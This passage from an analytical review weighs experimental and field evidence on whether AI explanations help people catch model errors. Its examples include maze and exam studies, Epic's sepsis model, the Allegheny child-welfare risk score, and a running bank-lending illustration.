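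The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is closer to the bank's situation, because its 320 participants worked from short tables of facts about a person. Half judged whether people's incomes were above a threshold, and the other half judged whether pupils would pass a class. GPT-4o, another language model, made the predictions and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It also wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A comparison group saw only the predictions.

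Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral text with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive text did not increase agreement beyond the level for neutral text, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated style unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the right answer after every case.

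*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on a real task. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage projects entered in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each project. Evaluators worked without AI, with the recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written reasons.

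Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the main result from the latest version of the researchers' paper. Recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not, although evaluators followed those more often. They became especially willing to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more projects that an independent expert panel would have passed. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the panel disagreed with it, but experts can also misjudge start-ups.

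Researchers can easily mistake this kind of compliance for success. An earlier version of the same study had the more hopeful title *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* summarised that version, calling the written reasons "particularly effective" and noting that evaluators were more likely to follow them. The results were less favourable when the evaluators' decisions were compared with the panel's.

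### Two studies in which text helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten difficult questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly. Each group of 20 students saw the model's answers in a different form.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
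|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also did better than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60 per cent on these questions, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

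Each group had only 20 students. Each student saw four wrong answers, so the 47.5 per cent correction rate is 38 out of 80, compared with 22 out of 80 for students who saw only the answers. The paper also gives the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake. The gain in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the rise in corrections needs to be replicated.

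The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, corrected only 16.2 per cent of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group. Students who saw the probability of each option had the highest rate, 37.5 per cent, though the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a further study, 27 students solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 per cent.

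Palod and colleagues tested arguments for and against an AI's answers. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI got four of the problems right and the rest wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
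| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 57.3 per cent of answers as correct, the same share as people who saw no text, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Seeing only arguments for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

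All four kinds of text widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the AI's full reasoning widened it as much as arguments for and against did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown those arguments did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when errors have serious consequences. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be due to chance.

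Users' preferences alone can't show which format works best. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for checking answers. With the formats they preferred, people more often saw errors in correct reasoning. They also placed high trust in these formats and were less willing to verify them.

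### Why do the results differ?

The next table shows how much adding text to the AI's answer changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Experiment | AI right | AI wrong | Text raises average accuracy if the AI is right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 | over 58% of cases |
| Khanna and colleagues, two versions | +6.3 or +4.3 | −4.9 or −4.6 | over 44% or 52% of cases |
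| Palod and colleagues, arguments for | +13.6 | −3.8 | over 22% of cases |
| Palod and colleagues, for and against | +7.3 | +7.3 | any share of cases |
| Cohen and colleagues, law test | +26.7 | +20.0 | any share of cases |

One likely reason for the difference is what the researchers asked the language model to write. For the law test, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option and showed students its text unedited, so a student could see when the case for another option was stronger. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude to explain only its best choice. GPT-4V's paragraphs about moles also gave reasons for the image model's answer. Readers who are given only reasons to agree have to think of the objections themselves.

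People may also gain more from text when they have almost no other way to judge an answer. Without any text, participants in the exam experiment accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Even one-sided text contained some physics or chemistry that they could use. Students answering the law questions could also check the text against the argument it discussed, which was on the screen, whereas someone looking at a photograph of a mole can't verify a diagnosis that way.

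The comparison group matters too. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations written by Bansal and colleagues, whose own experiment found that these lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. That experiment compared the explanations with an answer plus the AI's confidence, which makes the results easier to reconcile. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the explanations look useful only when compared with the answer alone. Students who saw them corrected 36.2 per cent of the wrong answers, hardly more than the 35.0 per cent among students who saw probabilities.

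Newer language models might improve or worsen these results. A more capable model might describe the weaknesses of a wrong answer more clearly, or defend that answer more convincingly. ChatGPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4V, wrote the most useful text in any of these experiments, but on a different task and with different instructions. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts through more recent models and, after comparing the texts, do not expect people to respond very differently.

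Palod and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of one-sided text, because their groups all saw answers from the same AI to the same kind of problem. People accepted 58.0 per cent of the wrong answers when the text argued only for the answer, and 46.9 per cent when it argued for and against it. An experiment with four wrong answers per person would need at least 80 people in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, but Palod and colleagues had 25.

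## Under what conditions do explanations help?

In the few experiments where explanations helped people catch errors, the explanation method seems to have mattered less than what users could check and what they already knew.

### Answers that the user can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Someone who sees only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze herself, which may take minutes. If the AI also draws the path, she can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

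Checking can make even a poor model useful. In another of their examples, a person sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and gets 80 per cent right on her own, while the AI gets only 10 per cent right. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself:

accuracy = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent

The same type of explanation can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the critic was disappointed overall.

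Highlighting can also expose a bad prediction when the model highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as an area outside the lung when it is looking for lung cancer. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason. The user may then reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

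Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people using the AI with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and did so after the results were published.

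*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in five experiments by varying how much work people saved by checking the AI's answer. The 731 participants, all online workers, solved mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI picked the right one 80 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's choice, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

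The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). On large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had expected an effect on medium mazes too, so people may bother to check an answer only when checking saves them a lot of work.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that written directions did not reduce overreliance on the AI for mazes of any size, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. Highlighting that changed colour at the wall worked better than plain highlighting. Paying people a bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

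These mazes were an unusually good case for explanations, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A list of reasons for a wrong credit estimate contains no mistake as visible as a path through a wall. Nobody can check on the day of the decision whether a loan will be repaid, either. Fok and Weld point out that of two borrowers with identical files, one may default and the other repay, and the loan officer could not tell from any explanation which one will default.

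The bank's officer can still check the inputs, such as whether the late payments are the applicant's. This lets her catch errors in the record, but not errors in how the model weighs it.

Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check it. This is true of mazes, where any path that reaches the exit proves the answer correct, even if the AI found that answer some other way. But it isn't true for the loan officer, who will spend her time checking the wrong fact if the explanation names an input that the model hardly used.

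### Information that the user lacks

Explanations can improve people's decisions only because people don't make full use of the facts by themselves. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) turn this into a calculation in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They start from the fact that a program computes an explanation from the case's facts and the model's output, so it adds no information about the borrower. A perfect reasoner who knew how every combination of facts relates to default would therefore gain nothing from it.

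The calculation estimates how well a perfect reasoner could do with different kinds of information. Suppose the bank asks its officers to decide 100 old applications with known outcomes, giving them the model's recommendation but no explanation. The results might look like this.

| What the perfect reasoner sees | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so always lends | 70 |
| The officers' decisions | 76 |
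| The officers' decisions and the explanations | 78 |
| The whole file | 85 |

An explanation could help officers get at most 85 − 76 = 9 more decisions right than they could with what they already know. The explanation's own content accounts for 78 − 76 = 2 of these. Officers can gain the other 7 only if reading the explanation leads them to use the rest of the file better. The bank can then run a trial, count how many more decisions officers get right with explanations than without, and compare that number with 9.

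Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what a perfect reasoner could have learned from the text, so they had a lot to gain. In the other, a study of book and beer reviews by Bansal and colleagues, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected.

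| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of important words | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heat map | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor results for books and beer if it had been applied beforehand. That is plausible, since most people can tell whether a beer review is favourable, but a prediction made after the results are known is weak support for the method.

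The gain from the random heat map is harder to explain. Accuracy rose by 7 points, even though random highlighting gave people no information about the review. People may have agreed with the model more often. The model was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so the whole gain would appear if people accepted both its right and its wrong answers about 9.5 percentage points more often. A bank that tests explanations on its officers should show some of them random explanations, to see how much of any improvement comes from the content.

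The method also assumes that the file holds everything relevant, although an officer who has met the applicant may know more. To check this, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing how well a perfect reasoner would do with the file alone and with the officers' decisions added. If the decisions help, the officers know something that isn't in the data. For text and images, where no two cases are the same, the researchers have to group similar cases before they can calculate anything, and the results depend partly on the grouping.

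Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people check the model's prediction. They argue that an explanation can also help by prompting people to use what they know, as when a warning that the model is unreliable makes a doctor look again. In the hotel review study, even random highlighting raised people's accuracy, which seems to support them. But Fok and Weld are asking when people with an AI do better than either the AI alone or people alone, and in that study the model alone still did better than people who had its help.

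### A reason to read and think

Explanations can help only if people read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues at the University of Bremen discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). Their participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Depending on the participant's group, the suggestion came with no explanation or with one in the form of highlighted facts, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

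To test whether people were reading the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong option. Of the people who received it, 87 per cent failed the test. This probably overstates how little people read in general, because the case was the easiest in the set and everyone who received the instruction had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had no obvious reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

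Spending longer on an explanation didn't necessarily make people better at judging the AI's suggestion. People given a text explanation took four times as long over their final answer as people given none, and were much more likely to change their minds when the AI disagreed with them. Among those with no experience of AI, people given text adopted the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 per cent. These subgroups are small and the analysis was unplanned, but the text seems to have persuaded inexperienced readers without helping them judge whether the AI was right.

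Explanations also take time to read. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right in 80 per cent of cases. Tutors took 5.9 seconds per decision with only the AI's answer and 10.3 seconds when it came with a written reason. The other participants took 6.9 and 11.9 seconds. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, and written reasons increased overreliance. An extra four or five seconds is negligible for a loan decision but would add up for someone who handles hundreds of alerts a day.

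A designer can also make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. The system can make users wait for the AI's output or decide before seeing it, although deciding first made little difference to accuracy when people judged photographs of skin. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations.

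However, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose the system its officers preferred might well choose the wrong one. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forced reflection made people accept fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. When a model is usually right, the loss can outweigh the gain. The bank's model is right in 80 of 100 cases, so officers see four right recommendations for every wrong one. Forced reflection would make officers more accurate only if their acceptance rate fell by more than four times as many percentage points for wrong recommendations as for right ones. The bank might accept a lower ratio if a bad loan costs it much more than a good loan earns.

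### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Another way to make people think is to withhold the recommendation. Researchers call a system evaluative if it gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help for people reporting illegal posts. EU law requires online platforms to accept such reports from users. The 450 participants, all in Germany, saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal, and were asked to choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

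The AI was designed to be wrong about one of the two illegal posts. It recommended a wrong provision to the group that received suggestions, and it gave the evaluative group stronger arguments for that same provision than for the others.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
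| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The evaluative design gained 28.0 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 4.7 when it was right. With p as the share of cases in which the AI is right,

change in average accuracy = (1 − p) × 28.0 − p × 4.7

The evaluative design has a net benefit if the AI is right in less than about 86 per cent of cases. The loss of 4.7 points could be due to chance, in which case the design might be better at any level of AI accuracy. It helped most when the wrong provision favoured by the AI was close to the right one. When the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, more people noticed the mistake with either design.

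The evaluative group made better choices but did not write better reasons for their reports. When the AI erred by favouring too broad a provision, 91.7 per cent of them asked for a severe measure, such as removing the post, compared with 81.5 per cent of the group with suggestions. This difference could be due to chance.

The evaluative group also differed in two ways, since it had no recommendation and saw arguments on both sides. Either change could have produced the gain. The results for book and beer reviews suggest that two-sided explanations aren't enough by themselves. One of the four kinds of explanation in that study covered both possible answers but kept the AI's recommendation, and Guo and colleagues put its effect at 0 points for books and −2 for beer. Those tasks were easier than choosing between sections of a criminal code, though. Sekwenz and colleagues also compared accuracy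 only between the two kinds of AI help, so their result doesn't show that the arguments were better than no AI.

### Explanations in the user's own terms

An expert may be able to check an explanation that a lay person can't, if it uses concepts the expert works with. Chanda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, using a system that justified its diagnoses with the visual signs dermatologists look for. A dermatologist can see whether a sign is present and, unlike the lay people who read GPT-4V's paragraphs about moles, knows how much it matters to the diagnosis.

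Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the mole was hard to judge. This fits the Bremen finding that people spend more time on the AI's output when it contradicts them. It also suggests that doctors will look least closely when they and the AI make the same mistake.

The explanations raised accuracy by a modest 2.8 points. Because the comparison was with predictions alone, the study doesn't show whether the same explanations would have worked less well in unfamiliar terms.

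### Would a confidence score do as well?

A model's confidence may be all the user needs to decide when to rely on the model. Fok and Weld suggest that a user should follow the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. The bank can use old applications to work out when that is, by separating those where the model's estimate is close to the 15 per cent limit from the rest.

| Estimate | Applications | Model right | Officers right on their own |
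|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the limit | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Close to the limit | 40 | 26 | 28 |

The model alone gets 80 right and the officers alone get 73. If the officers follow the model when its estimate is far from the limit and decide for themselves when it is close, they get 54 + 28 = 82 right without any explanation, so explanations would have to beat 82.

Confidence scores don't help users catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. The bank's model, for example, underestimates the risk for many first-time borrowers, even when its confidence is high. The score also doesn't reveal when an applicant's record contains someone else's late payments, because it would be the same if the payments were hers. With an explanation that names the late payments, the officer at least knows what to look up.

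### What the bank can find out before deployment

The bank can test most of these conditions on old applications, although it knows the outcomes only for loans that it made.

| Condition | Test before deployment |
|---|---|
| Checking is cheaper than deciding from scratch | Time a few officers doing each |
| Officers have something to gain | Compare their decisions with the best possible use of the file |
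| Explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of right ones | Mix the two and ask officers to tell them apart |
| Confidence matches accuracy | Compare estimates with actual defaults, separately for each type of borrower |
| Officers read the explanations and reject more wrong recommendations | Run a randomised trial with known errors, and include groups that see only confidence scores or random explanations |

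The last test is the least reliable guide to what will happen after deployment. Loan officers in a trial know that someone is watching them and that no real loan depends on their answers. An afternoon's trial also can't show whether they will keep reading the explanations after the model has seemed right on several hundred applications.

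## What do models in daily use show?

A loan officer can look up facts that participants in most experiments never see, and she remembers the model's past mistakes. She may also have a queue of cases and a manager who asks why she overruled the model. These conditions could make her better or worse at catching errors than a participant in an online experiment, so experiments alone can't establish how well people oversee models in practice.

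Researchers have closely studied two models in daily use. American hospitals use one to warn of sepsis, and a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the other to score calls.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

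In a confidential information sheet, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This means the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without in roughly four out of five pairs, compared with half for guessing. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told Contagion in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) that the developer alone decides what goes into such a sheet.

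In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

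Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He also says Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Epic replied that the Michigan definition was too broad and produced more false positives, and that the 183 patients were exactly the kind the model was meant to find.

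Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used data from 77,582 stays at the same hospital and counted an order for a test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
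|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks good in the first row and useless in the last. Earlier scores also use less patient data, so the drop in performance isn't an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors' orders. But hospitals buy an early warning system to identify patients like those in the last row, whom nobody has begun to test or treat.

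### Which part of an explanation would have exposed the fault?

A precise statement of the model's purpose would have come closest to pointing to this fault. If Epic had written that the model predicts sepsis that clinicians later bill for, dated from when they act on it, a hospital would have had reason to ask whether the alert would arrive too late. The labelling entry in a provenance record would have given it the same reason. The rest of the record, such as which three health systems and which years the data came from, would have justified a local test but would not have pointed to the fault.

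The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor was another clue. The model was a logistic regression, so anyone with the formula could in principle have worked through it. According to Epic, administrators could see the full formula and the inputs (MedCity News, 2021). Access to a readable formula was evidently not enough, because the reader also had to ask whether the doctor would already know each fact when the alert appeared.

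An explanation of each score would have been a less reliable clue. A doctor who read "antibiotics ordered" beside an alert might have realised that the score reflected her own suspicion, or she might have taken the alert as confirmation. There was no alert in the 1,709 stays that the model missed, so nobody would have seen an explanation attached to one.

No description of the model could have replaced the test on outside patients. US rules later required suppliers to provide "source attributes", which include the results of such tests, but suppliers may mark those results as unavailable.

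### What happened to the model afterwards

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with a large collection of decision trees, let hospitals tune the model on their own patients' data, and adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

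In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version is harder to read but predicts better, though the new definition and the local tuning may explain more of the improvement than the trees do.

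When the new version is set to catch 60 per cent of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the outcome that makes it look correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

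In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The old alert may have been useful despite its poor accuracy. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care with a sepsis alert hidden, or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw the alert. Patients with a visible alert received antibiotics significantly faster. The benefit may have come largely from involving a pharmacist. The trial compared an alert with no alert, so it can't show whether explaining the alert would have helped.

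### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from administrative records. One part of the model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other estimates the chance of another report to the hotline. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

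The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero when the true value was higher, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners took some account of the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after August 2016, but its selection changed. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted a mandatory flag, the share it investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

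Screeners still departed from the score more often when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the first group and in 15 per cent of the second, so the screeners seem to have detected real risk. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores.

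Even in the top range, they corrected only some of the errors. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those flagged only because of a scoring error.

These results don't show that the screeners noticed the fault. Suppose a screener hears an alarming call and would give it an 18, but the screen shows 12. If she settles on something in between, she will investigate more often than if she relied on the 12 alone, without suspecting that it is a mistake. Whether she suspects a mistake makes no difference to the child, but the county can't count on a screener who doesn't to report a broken database query.

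De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a displayed score as wrong if it differed from the score recalculated from correct inputs. The screeners made up for bad inputs, but the study doesn't show whether they could correct a model that gave the right inputs the wrong weights. Some of the recalculated scores also reflect facts that changed after the call, such as whom the county had identified as the perpetrator.

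### How they managed without explanations

The tool showed a score but not how it was calculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think three advantages helped the screeners. They had heard the call, which the model had not used. They could open the county's records, which still had the correct values where the model had received zeros. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. New staff who have always had a score may not learn to do that.

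An explanation might have helped further. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family whose file showed four, a screener could have spotted the fault itself and told someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider that staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. No screener saw an explanation, so the study can't show which would have happened.

Later interviews suggest that the screeners did not know much about the model. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used it. How far the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the data, what they believed about the tool's strengths and weaknesses, and the pressure they felt from the agency. They did know that the model predicted events over the next two years, whereas they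 were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Knowing the model's purpose gave them a reason to depart from a score even when it was calculated correctly.

### Is human oversight a false comfort?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people can't provide the oversight that governments rely on. He examined 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may use their own judgement, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green finds most research contradicts. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as by detaining people whose scores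 favoured release.

He therefore thinks the policies do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable and shifting the blame for its errors onto junior staff. He would require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

Allegheny's screeners did limit the damage from wrong scores, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. Green gives the study only half a sentence before citing another in which a model's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two findings are compatible if oversight works where people have their own information and the skill to use it. The case also makes his demand for evidence look harder to meet, because the best evidence about the screeners comes from an accidental fault in a tool already in use.

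The sepsis model isn't a government tool, but it supports Green on a different point. Doctors did not depend on it to recognise sepsis. In 84.8 per cent of the sepsis stays that Kamran and colleagues studied, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. But because a doctor sees one patient at a time, even a competent one could be unaware that the model missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers measured that rate using tens of thousands of records.

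### Field trials of explanations

Neither case compares overseers who saw explanations with overseers who did not. Field trials that make this comparison seem to be very rare. The closest of the recent experiments is the start-up screening study by Lane and colleagues, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without written reasons. The study shows that reasons can do harm on real material, but it does not show what happens after people have used the same model for months.

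De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically run their study as a randomised trial, since it would mean showing screeners wrong scores about real children. An organisation could instead randomise the explanations, leave the scores alone and wait for faults to occur, but it would need many of them. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 applications the bank handles each year contain a serious mistake in the record. If officers catch 40 per cent of these mistakes without explanations and 50 per cent with them, the bank would need about 385 faulty records in each group to detect the difference reliably. Collecting them would take nearly eight years, and the bank could count only the mistakes that somebody eventually discovered.
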